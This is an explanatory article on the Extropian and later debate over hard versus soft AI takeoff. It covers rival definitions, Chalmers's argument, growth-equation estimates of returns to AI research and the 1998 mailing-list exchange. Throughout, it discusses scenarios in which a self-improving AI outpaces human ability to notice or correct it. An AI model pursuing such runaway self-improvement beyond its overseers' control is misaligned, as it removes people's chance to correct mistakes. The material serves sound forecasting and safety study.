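# Hard takeoff: the Extropian debate over how fast a self-improving AI could become superintelligent

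## What is a hard takeoff, and who were the Extropians?

A hard takeoff, commonly nicknamed "foom", is a hypothetical rise of artificial intelligence from about human level to vastly superhuman level within minutes to months, too fast for society to respond. A soft takeoff is the same rise spread over years or decades. The Extropians, a movement of transhumanists (people who want technology to lift the limits on human lifespan and ability), regularly argued about the two possibilities on their email lists from the late 1990s. The argument was most heated in 2010 and 2011.

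In a hypothetical hard takeoff, a laboratory has a program that writes AI software about as well as the laboratory's engineers do. On Monday the engineers set it to work on its own code. By Tuesday it runs several times faster and uses methods the engineers would need a week to understand. By Friday it outperforms every human expert in every field, and almost nobody outside the laboratory has heard of it.

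A soft takeoff could start with the same program in the same place, but each new version would need half a year of computing, or its progress would depend on real-world experiments, which take just as long however intelligent the experimenter is. Both constraints come from the entry on takeoff in the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate later continued. Rival firms would catch up, people who lost jobs to the programs would find others, and parliaments would pass laws and then amend them. It would take twenty years for the machines to leave human experts far behind. The outcome might be the same, but people would have many more chances to notice and correct mistakes along the way.

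Both stories begin with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do, and end with superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took part in the Extropian discussions of the 1990s. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay for the website Edge that predates his book of the same name, defines superintelligence as general intelligence far beyond that of the most capable people in every important kind of thinking. The essay also sketches a route to it. A "seed AI", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an AI that can understand and rewrite itself, makes a smarter version of itself, which makes a smarter one still, and each round takes less time than the one before. This process is called recursive self-improvement. The runaway growth it might cause is called an intelligence explosion, a name the statistician I. J. Good gave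 it in 1965. In Bostrom's sketch, the explosion is over in weeks or hours.

An intelligence explosion need not be a hard takeoff, although people often use the terms interchangeably. "Intelligence explosion" describes a mechanism, in which better AI produces better AI, while "hard takeoff" describes how fast AI improves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, describes AI that can stand in for human researchers compressing decades of progress into "years or months", a range that includes both soft and hard takeoffs. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel counted even a century-long rise as an explosion. A hard takeoff could also happen without an intelligence explosion. If the owners of a human-level program suddenly gave it ten thousand times as much hardware, it might far surpass people within a week without redesigning anything.

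### Three definitions and one test case

LessWrong's wiki calls a takeoff hard if it happens within minutes, days or months, and soft if it takes years or decades. An older copy of the entry, LessWrong's *AI takeoff*, gives the same time spans, so the usage has been stable.

Bostrom split the scale into three in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Daniel Kokotajlo's summary for the research project AI Impacts, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A blogger's notes on the chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), include Bostrom's remark about the fast case: "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." In a fast takeoff, everything depends on preparations people have already made, whereas a slow one leaves society time to adapt.

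In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test of takeoff speed based on world economic output rather than the abilities of the machines. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The same rule applies at other scales, so an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which is growth of a little under 3 percent a year. A four-year doubling needs about 19 percent a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100 percent. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought weaker AI systems would transform the economy before the strongest ones arrived.

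If an AI reached human level on the first of January and became superintelligent at the end of September, each of the three definitions would classify its takeoff differently.

| Definition | Fastest class | Middle class | Slowest class | Nine-month rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | Hard: minutes, days or months | None | Soft: years or decades | Hard |
| Bostrom | Fast: minutes to days | Moderate: months or years | Slow: decades or centuries | Moderate |
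| Christiano | Fast: a one-year doubling of output with no complete four-year doubling before it | None | Slow: a complete four-year doubling comes first | Depends on the years before |

Two people with identical forecasts could therefore describe them as "hard" and "moderate". Under Christiano's test, we can't classify the takeoff without knowing how the economy grew beforehand. If weaker AI had already helped world output double over four years, the takeoff was slow, even though its last stage took nine months. It was fast if output was still growing 3 percent annually just before it doubled within a year.

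*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Yudkowsky distrusts the test because regulators can keep useful but imperfect AI products, such as self-driving cars, off the market for years, while a dangerous AI needs nobody's approval to do harm. Economic output might then show little effect from AI before a disaster, even if the underlying technology had improved smoothly.

Anyone with the figures can apply this test to the past, unlike the other two. Kokotajlo applied it to estimates of world output going back deep into prehistory and found only two apparent cases of a fast takeoff, neither of them the Industrial Revolution. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as four thousand. It probably also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of farming, with no sign of an earlier doubling within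 24,000 years. Records from such remote times are very thin, so the two cases are weak precedents for AI. Oddly, when applied at any scale, the test can class a change that took a thousand years as fast, because it compares the pace of growth with the pace that came before.

It can also classify a change as slow even if anyone living through that change would find it sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this with a simple model. The model assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly, so world output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output stays fixed at 100, the figures are as follows.

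| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 2 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 4 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling runs from year 5 to year 6. Over the four years before it, total output rises from 101.2 to 200, just short of doubling, and any ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so this takeoff counts as slow. Yet an economist looking at the figures in year 2 would have seen nothing unusual, and four years later the economy is doubling annually. The classification is also sensitive to the growth rate. If AI output quadrupled each year, the first one-year doubling would begin when total output had risen by only about half, and the same test would classify the takeoff as fast.

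### Speed, abruptness, locality and extent

Some of the confusion comes from the word "hard". LessWrong's wiki defines a hard takeoff as a fast, abrupt and local increase in capability that ends with an AI able to control the fate of civilization. A takeoff could have some of these four properties and lack the others.

A takeoff is fast if AI gets from one level of ability to another in little time, and abrupt if its ability jumps off the earlier trend. Ability that doubled every year, then every month, then every day would produce a very fast takeoff with no jump. A single discovery might put AI ten years ahead of its trend overnight and still leave decades of work before superintelligence. Some writers define a hard takeoff by the jump alone. The introduction to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a 2021 discussion between Christiano and Yudkowsky, describes the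 soft view as a continuous ramp of investment and capability and the hard view as a "phase change", and doesn't define either by a number of days or years. The textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA defines a fast takeoff as one that takes days or even hours, and treats continuity as a separate question.

Whether a change looks like a jump depends partly on what one measures. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year, though nobody can measure it well. In the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about some benchmark, but in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. The growth in IQ is equally smooth in both years, but anyone who watched only the effects would think there had been a sudden jump.

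Locality is the claim that one project or one AI makes the leap while the rest of the world stays roughly where it was. Bostrom paired it with abruptness in 2009, when he contrasted an "abrupt and singular" transition with a "more gradual and multi-polar" one, but a takeoff could be local or abrupt without being both. If fifty companies bought the same chips and read the same papers, all fifty might improve rapidly in the same spring, and the takeoff would be fast without being local. A secret government programme that pulled ahead of everyone over thirty years would be local and slow.

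*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* separates the question of how much more capable than people AIs could become from the question of how much time and how many resources they would need to get there. For example, a program that went from mediocre engineer to excellent engineer in an afternoon and then stopped improving would have improved very quickly, but only by a limited amount.

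The measured length of a takeoff also depends on the chosen endpoint. Bostrom's book distinguishes the point where a single system matches the whole of human civilization from a higher level, "strong superintelligence". The AI in the test case might need nine months to surpass the best individual experts and another six years to surpass humanity as a whole, so its takeoff would be hard by the first endpoint and soft by the second. The starting point matters as much. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Yudkowsky's 2008 forecast as a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting.

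None of these properties determines when AGI will arrive. Bostrom thought in 2009 that human-level AI might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries, and that nobody could know which. He still expected the step from there to superintelligence to be much quicker. It is consistent to expect AGI only in 2200 but think it will become superintelligent within a weekend, or to expect AGI next year and superintelligence decades later.

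*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. One reason to think so is that an AGI that arrived later might find more idle computers to spread onto, which would make a hard takeoff easier.

### The Extropians and their lists

Max More, who had moved to California from Britain, and Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. Bell coined the word as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. They later founded the Extropy Institute. The Institute's *Next Steps* (2006), the letter that announced its closing, dates the founding to 1990, while Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* dates it to 1992. The earlier date seems more likely, since it comes from the Institute itself and the Institute's email list is usually dated to 1991.

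Not every transhumanist was an Extropian. In October 1997 Bostrom explained on the list that extropianism added a political doctrine to transhumanism, something like anarcho-capitalism. More later distanced himself from that doctrine. The list also drew people who did not want to join anything. Bostrom remembers Robin Hanson (now an economist), Anders Sandberg (then a neuroscience student in Sweden) and Hal Finney among the more thoughtful regulars of the mid-1990s. He thinks the list may have mattered more than the Institute's conferences, though he concedes that the quality of the posts varied greatly.

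The Extropy Institute's board voted unanimously to close it in 2006 because it considered the institute's mission essentially complete. The institute's second mailing list, extropy-chat, continued, and the quarrels of 2010 and 2011 took place there. The surviving archive of the first list runs from 1996 to 2003, according to a comment on *AI Risk & Opportunity*. A reader of *An interactive version of the Extropians mailing list* found a gap of about a year and a half between the end of that archive and the start of the extropy-chat archive.

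Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, posted to the Extropians list and in 2000 co-founded the Singularity Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute was founded to speed up AI development, but as Yudkowsky grew concerned about the risks, it turned to the problem of making AI whose goals would stay good for people. He also started his own list, SL4, short for "Shock Level 4", the top of his scale for how startling a futurist idea is.

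Membership overlapped heavily. According to a copy of a Wikipedia article at doc.surf, Yudkowsky, Hanson, Bostrom, Finney and the computer scientist Wei Dai were all on the Extropians list. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, Dai (2010) told readers of another list, about theories on which all possible universes exist, that many Singularity Institute people had followed that list for years. He added that Bostrom sat on the Institute's advisory board, and that the institute Bostrom had founded at Oxford sponsored LessWrong, which Yudkowsky effectively owned. Forecasts still differed. Bostrom reports that some transhumanists thought a sudden leap likely, while others thought progress in AI would probably never bring any very sudden change.

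## Why might an AI that improves itself speed up?

Most arguments for a hard takeoff build on one that Good published in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than its own designers. Each machine could then build a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

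Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the last step of Good's argument need not follow. Good did not specify how long each machine would need to design the next. Each AI might design a better successor but take longer than its predecessor did, because good ideas become harder to find or because something else that research needs runs short.

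### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that opponents could point to the step they rejected. He ranked machines at three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is at least as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. His premises are:

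1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

All three premises hold only "absent defeaters", which for Chalmers included disasters, loss of interest and deliberate prevention. He allowed centuries for "before long" and decades for "soon after", though he thought years would also be a reasonable guess for the later steps. Someone could therefore accept every premise and still expect a soft takeoff.

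He gave two main reasons to believe the first premise. If the brain is a machine, engineers should eventually be able to reproduce its workings in another machine. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers required an "extendible" method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but people can't have more intelligent children by getting better at it. Whole brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a particular brain as software, may not be extendible either, because a more exact copy is still only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is probably extendible, because if one learning algorithm yields a human-level AI, a better algorithm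 or a longer training run should yield a better AI. Chalmers thought that even emulation would help people find an extendible method, for example by running emulated researchers on faster hardware.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012) that no extendible method exists if P ≠ NP. Most computer scientists believe this conjecture, which says that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not always quick to find. It is easy to check a school timetable for clashes, for example, but the time that known methods need to find a timetable without clashes can grow exponentially with the size of the school. If P ≠ NP, no method can find one quickly in every case. McDermott's definition of an extendible method required each improved program to solve larger problems of this kind in a reasonable time, which the conjecture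 rules out.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute thought the conjecture was probably true but irrelevant, because an intelligence explosion only needs a program that improves until it vastly outperforms people, and people can't solve the hardest timetables quickly either. Muehlhauser reported that McDermott agreed with this rebuttal. After a reader raised McDermott's complaint that Chalmers never showed existing methods to be extendible enough, Muehlhauser conceded that the rebuttal didn't answer everything in McDermott's paper. That complaint seems more serious, because a method that allows one more improvement and then stalls would satisfy Chalmers's definition without producing an explosion.

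The third premise therefore requires continued improvement. Chalmers called the necessary assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation were 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original system. If the gains instead halved with each generation, starting at 10 percent, an endless series of generations would add only about 21 percent altogether.

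The computer scientist Edward Felten later made a similar objection, that self-improvement can have diminishing returns. A more intelligent AI is better at finding improvements, but the remaining ones may be harder to find.

Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replied that fairly small differences in ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example was Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This is weak evidence, because Turing worked in a new field where the easy ideas were still available. When a journal devoted a special issue to the paper, Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

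Even if the thesis holds, the takeoff may not be hard. If each generation took a year and was 10 percent more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase would take 49 years. The pace quickens only if the generations get shorter or the gains get bigger.

### The growth equation

Economists have a standard equation for research that gets harder as it progresses. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, applies it to software:

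dA/dt = k · E^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the capability of the software. One can think of it as the number of equally good AI researchers that a fixed stock of computers can run. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises. E is research effort, the number of researchers working, whether people or programs. The constant k sets the scale and depends on how productive the researchers are at the start.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for crowding among researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only about 41 percent, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

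The exponent β (beta) allows for the possibility that good ideas run out. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, so the rate halves if β is 1 and doesn't change if β is 0.

As long as people do the research, E depends on how many the laboratories hire. If AIs do all of it on a fixed stock of computers, doubling A doubles the number of researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for E makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the extra researchers more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find, and growth accelerates. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

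The loop accelerates only if the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, is greater than 1. In principle, people can estimate r from history, because it is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

For example, suppose the first doubling of A after AIs take over the research lasts 12 months, and λ is 1. Each later doubling then takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before it. Ten doublings multiply A by 1,024.

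| β | r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 16 days | About 40 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 17 months | 4 years | About 23 years | About 75 years |

With β at 0.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. A real program would run into some physical limit first. But the tenth doubling takes about two weeks, and by then people would have very little time to react to each improvement.

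But an r above 1 isn't enough for a hard takeoff. Even with r at twice that threshold, the ten doublings take forty months, which is a soft takeoff by LessWrong's definition. To fit them into a week, the first would have to take about two days. Whether the doublings get shorter depends on r, but their total length also depends on how fast research is going when the loop closes. Someone who expects a takeoff within a week therefore needs a reason to believe both that r is above 1 and that the first doubling would take only about two days.

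A 1996 calculation by Yudkowsky, which Chalmers quotes as a short version of the "speed explosion", corresponds to an extreme case of the equation, with λ at 1 and β at 0. It assumes that computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the designers experience time, and that faster chips never get any harder to design. Once AIs are the designers, faster computers make them work faster, so the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to four years. Yudkowsky later marked the article containing the calculation as obsolete.

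### Bostrom's ratio, Yudkowsky's returns and Hutter's distinction

Bostrom uses a simpler formula in his book *Superintelligence*. The rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. He expects optimisation power to surge once the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does.

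In the growth equation, E^λ corresponds to optimisation power, and the rest gives the recalcitrance, which is proportional to A^(β−1). If β is 1, recalcitrance is constant. If β is 0.5, it falls as the system improves. Yet an economist would say that ideas get harder to find in both cases, because β is above 0. The two descriptions are compatible because, when β is 0.5, each further *percentage* gain in capability takes more effort than the last, but each further *unit* takes less. People can therefore disagree about whether AI research is "getting harder" simply because some are measuring percentage gains and others are measuring units.

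In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intellectual work an AI can do after using its work to develop better algorithms or faster computers. He looked for evidence in chess programs, economic growth and human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew several-fold over a few million years, and he argued that natural selection would not have kept favouring organs that use so much energy if the benefits had been falling off steeply. He may be right, but evolution didn't make the brain any better at redesigning brains, so this evidence can't settle what happens when a system redesigns itself. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) relies on recent machine learning data instead, and cites his conclusion that an explosion could last "months or years, or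 days or seconds".

All of these formulas treat capability as a single quantity, although an AI can become faster without becoming smarter. Chalmers treated the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter developed the point in his 2012 reply. If a whole society of programs ran a thousand times faster, along with its simulated surroundings, the programs would notice only that the outside world had slowed down. None of them would have become more intelligent. But the society would do a thousand years of thinking in one year of outside time, so its speed alone could overwhelm people.

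A thousandfold rise in A might mean a thousand times as many researchers of the same quality, and a thousand competent engineers may never have the idea that one brilliant engineer would have. A hard takeoff ends in vastly superhuman AI, so the argument also needs some way to convert between more thinking and better thinking. Davidson and Houlden use a rough estimate from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He guesses that a millionfold increase in effective compute (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software) might allow a thousand times as many AIs, each thinking four times as fast and surpassing the top human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and an average one in the field.

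### How large is r?

In a paper written at Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimate r at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They start from Epoch AI's data on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Each time the number of researchers in that field doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times. Davidson and Houlden then make five adjustments.

| What the estimate takes into account | r |
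|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also gives more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| The computing available for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would have no larger machines to find new ideas on | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The adjustments are much larger than the gap between the result and the threshold. If the fifth estimate had been 1.4 instead of 1.7, the last would have been just below 1. Davidson and Houlden therefore give only about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate at all after the initial jump, and they call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

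The initial jump from full automation matters more for speed than the exact value of r. They assume that AI software has lately doubled in efficiency every three months and that full automation would make progress about eight times as fast, so the first doubling would take about 11 days. With r at 1.2 and their central values for the other exponents, each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before, and ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take about 14 weeks. If r were 0.8, each doubling would take longer than the one before, but ten would still take only about 21 weeks. These totals hold r constant, whereas in their model it falls as software improves.

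Simulations in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which let all the inputs vary, give about a 60 percent chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten. The eightfold jump is partly a guess. A reader on LessWrong complained that half the inputs to the estimated speed-up came from asking five employees of AI companies, and worried that the formal presentation would make such guesses look like evidence.

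The best data come from chess. Developers of the chess program Stockfish measure how much each change improves its play, and Epoch AI converted those gains into equivalent amounts of extra computing. It measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran. This gave an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be a little above 1. The central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. Each of these relies on a single average growth rate, however, and Epoch AI puts more weight on chess. Epoch AI's estimates also cover a period of rapid hardware improvement, which may have made some of the software ideas possible and so inflated r.

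Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is wide. A count of papers on language models also misses ideas borrowed from elsewhere. For example, the design behind most language models uses a technique that drew heavily on work in computer vision.

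They tried a second method with figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold, its staff grew about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled. Weighting computing at two-thirds of research effort and staff at one-third gives an r of about 0.96. The real figure may be higher, because this method leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly.

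All these estimates assume that research effort can grow as fast as the number of AI researchers. If computing for experiments stays fixed, extra researchers may add much less. On one common economic assumption, Ho and Whitfill calculate that this cuts every estimate to about a third, putting them all below 1. In the 2025 paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the outcome depends on how easily extra thinking can replace computing in research.

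Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the growth equation applies to an intelligence explosion. Economists designed it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply the number of researchers many times within a few years. The equation doesn't limit how much work researchers can do in parallel, so according to it, enough of them could make any amount of progress almost at once, when in reality they would still have to wait for experiments to end. Counting copies also may not measure what people mean by intelligence, since an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably have little effect on the world.

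Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, take a more favourable view of the same estimates. They calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half of full automation. They describe the evidence as preliminary and mixed, and the obstacles they list include computing, data, tasks that are hard to automate and slow processes such as training runs. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

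Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partly automated AI research already meets the condition for acceleration. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. They roughly calculate that a one-point rise in the index must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for self-improvement to accelerate without outside help. Since the launch of coding agents, the productivity gain per point has been about 9 percent, though it seems to be rising.

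A single measure of returns may also be too simple. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds. Efficiency returns depend on how much more AI labour the same computers can supply as software improves. Capability returns depend on how quickly better AI takes over the tasks that only people can do. In this model, an explosion requires both to exceed 1. A laboratory that could run a million times as many AI researchers would gain little if they all had to wait for the same few human decisions.

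### Hardware and physical limits

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed stock of computers. Tom Davidson and other researchers at Forethought distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves its software, designs better chips, or builds more factories to make chips. The software loop is the quickest, because a developer can put an improved AI to work on the next version almost immediately. Chan and colleagues note that better hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. A takeoff within days would therefore have to come from software, or from computers that already existed.

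Software can't improve forever either. No program will ever make a pocket calculator perform like a top human expert. Davidson and Houlden estimate how far away the limit is by comparing AI with the brain. A person's lifetime of learning takes very roughly 10^24 calculations, and they assume that training the first AI able to automate all AI research would take 10^28. Matching the brain would thus make training about ten thousand times as efficient. They think software could go well beyond that, because people don't live long enough to learn from much data and spend most of their time on things unrelated to their work. Their final range for the possible improvement is a factor of a million (10^6) to 10^16, and they call the remaining uncertainty massive. Even the low end leaves room for about twenty doublings, so the limits of software need not stop a takeoff early.

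More hardware would also make the threshold matter less. If people keep adding computers, the number of AIs doing research grows even when software improves slowly. For technology across the whole economy, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, so r is about 0.3, and a closed loop with those values would slow down rapidly. But if effective research effort grew fivefold every year for a decade, the same equation would give more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate in that decade.

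## How did the argument start among the Extropians?

In September 1998 Robin Hanson organised a debate on the Extropians list about the "singularity", a word that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had popularised for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he asked 34 people for comments and got them from 13. Vinge replied, and anyone on the list could join in from 6 to 20 September.

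In 1993 Vinge had predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. In a passage quoted in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, the collection of the thirteen replies, he wondered what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the machines woke up.

Vinge argued by analogy with evolution. Natural selection can test a design only by building it and seeing whether it survives. People can simulate the outcome in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Computers would run such simulations faster still, and Vinge expected this to speed up progress by a similar factor.

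### Hanson, Finney and More on Vinge's timing

On 7 September Hanson told the list that timing was the central issue. He said most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become unimaginably strange after another billion years of improving their technology. But he saw no analysis to support Vinge's view that the same change could happen within a few years.

Hanson took Vinge to be claiming that progress gets faster as the processors behind it get faster. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years, although human brains had not become any faster. He also argued that the pace of progress had hardly changed during the twentieth century, even though computers had sped up enormously.

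Hal Finney answered in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) that computers had perhaps made little difference because the world still had so little computing power compared with brainpower. On current trends, he argued, computers would overtake all human brains combined within a few decades, and might later exceed them by a factor of millions. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as ours, the world's ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor.

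Hanson replied that even if all this were true, total computing power would double about every two years, so the economy might too. That is about 41 percent growth a year, far beyond anything in history, but he wasn't sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Finney's argument weakens Hanson's second objection, since a small input can grow a great deal before anyone notices its effects. But it implies only a steady rate of growth, unless the computers also shorten their own doubling time.

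Max More was sure that people would build human-level AI, but he doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and hadn't used it to make people any smarter. Even a very fast AI would have to wait for experiments and slower colleagues, and it would need money and people's cooperation to change anything. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity," in which large gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

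The comparison with cognitive scientists is weak because an AI could copy its own code, alter the copy and test it the same afternoon, which they can't do with a brain. This objection doesn't affect More's point about waiting for experiments, which became one of the standard arguments for a soft takeoff.

### The terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff"

In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, his reply to the list on 16 September, Vinge (1998) divided the possibilities into no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff, but he didn't define the terms. They were probably not new, because Hanson had already quoted "soft take-off" as Vinge's phrase for a change lasting about a century, in comments written before the open debate. It is unclear who used the terms first.

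The terms also changed in meaning. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge described a soft takeoff as one that takes years, and whose exact beginning and end people might dispute.

In the 1998 post he also ranked the outcomes he would bet on, though he called such a bet foolish. A "very hard takeoff" came first. He expected it to come from fine-grained distributed systems, meaning large numbers of small processors working together, rather than from the more familiar scenario of a single program rewriting itself in a laboratory. The second was that no singularity would happen, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Two gentler routes tied for third: technology that amplifies human intelligence, and "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's idea of humanity and its machines merging into a kind of superorganism.

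Hanson gave up trying to focus the debate on one specific claim. He wrote that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge had dramatic opinions about the speed of those changes but was unwilling to defend them. Two days later Yudkowsky posted a parody of the debate in the style of the King James Bible, in which everyone sees the singularity in terms of his own profession and nobody changes his mind.

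### Computers that design computers

Yudkowsky was willing to defend a fast takeoff. On 18 September Hanson examined Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, in which computers design faster computers and each doubling takes half as long as the last. Hanson called it the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth and tried two interpretations of it.

If the doubling time depends on how much thinking all of humanity does, it should have shortened as the population tripled after 1930, but it had not shortened accordingly. If it depends only on the thinking that goes into hardware research, doubling the number of hardware researchers next year should halve the doubling time, which Hanson didn't believe. He asked whether anyone had figures on how many people did such research.

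Yudkowsky answered that the calculation only illustrated positive feedback, and agreed that it did not describe a plausible future. He considered it pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computers and any improvement in the quality of thought. He thought he could build a transhuman intelligence within five years if he had as much computing power as a human brain and a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. With much less computing power, the work might take ten years, but he thought a substantial fraction of the 1998 internet would be enough.

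This was a statement of confidence in his own design, as he freely admitted. It gave the others nothing they could check.

Another member, Damien Sullivan, noticed that the loop in Yudkowsky's calculation already existed. Engineers used each generation of chips to design the next, and could hardly have designed it otherwise. He expected this to continue but saw no reason for it to produce explosive growth instead of ordinary exponential growth.

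### Sharp snaps and bottlenecks

In *Human AI to superhuman*, a post dated 8 September, Yudkowsky (1998) had already given a more general reason for expecting a fast takeoff. He predicted that a seed AI would develop in "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". He reasoned that the AI would shoot ahead if each gain in intelligence made it efficient enough to find the next, and would otherwise get stuck until people improved it or gave it more computing power. A slow, steady climb would require a balance between the two, which he thought unlikely.

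He expected the first bottleneck to come below human intelligence. People would spend a long time adding computers and adjusting the code before the AI broke through. His model was EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program of the early 1980s, which could revise its own rules of thumb but needed new subjects to work on.

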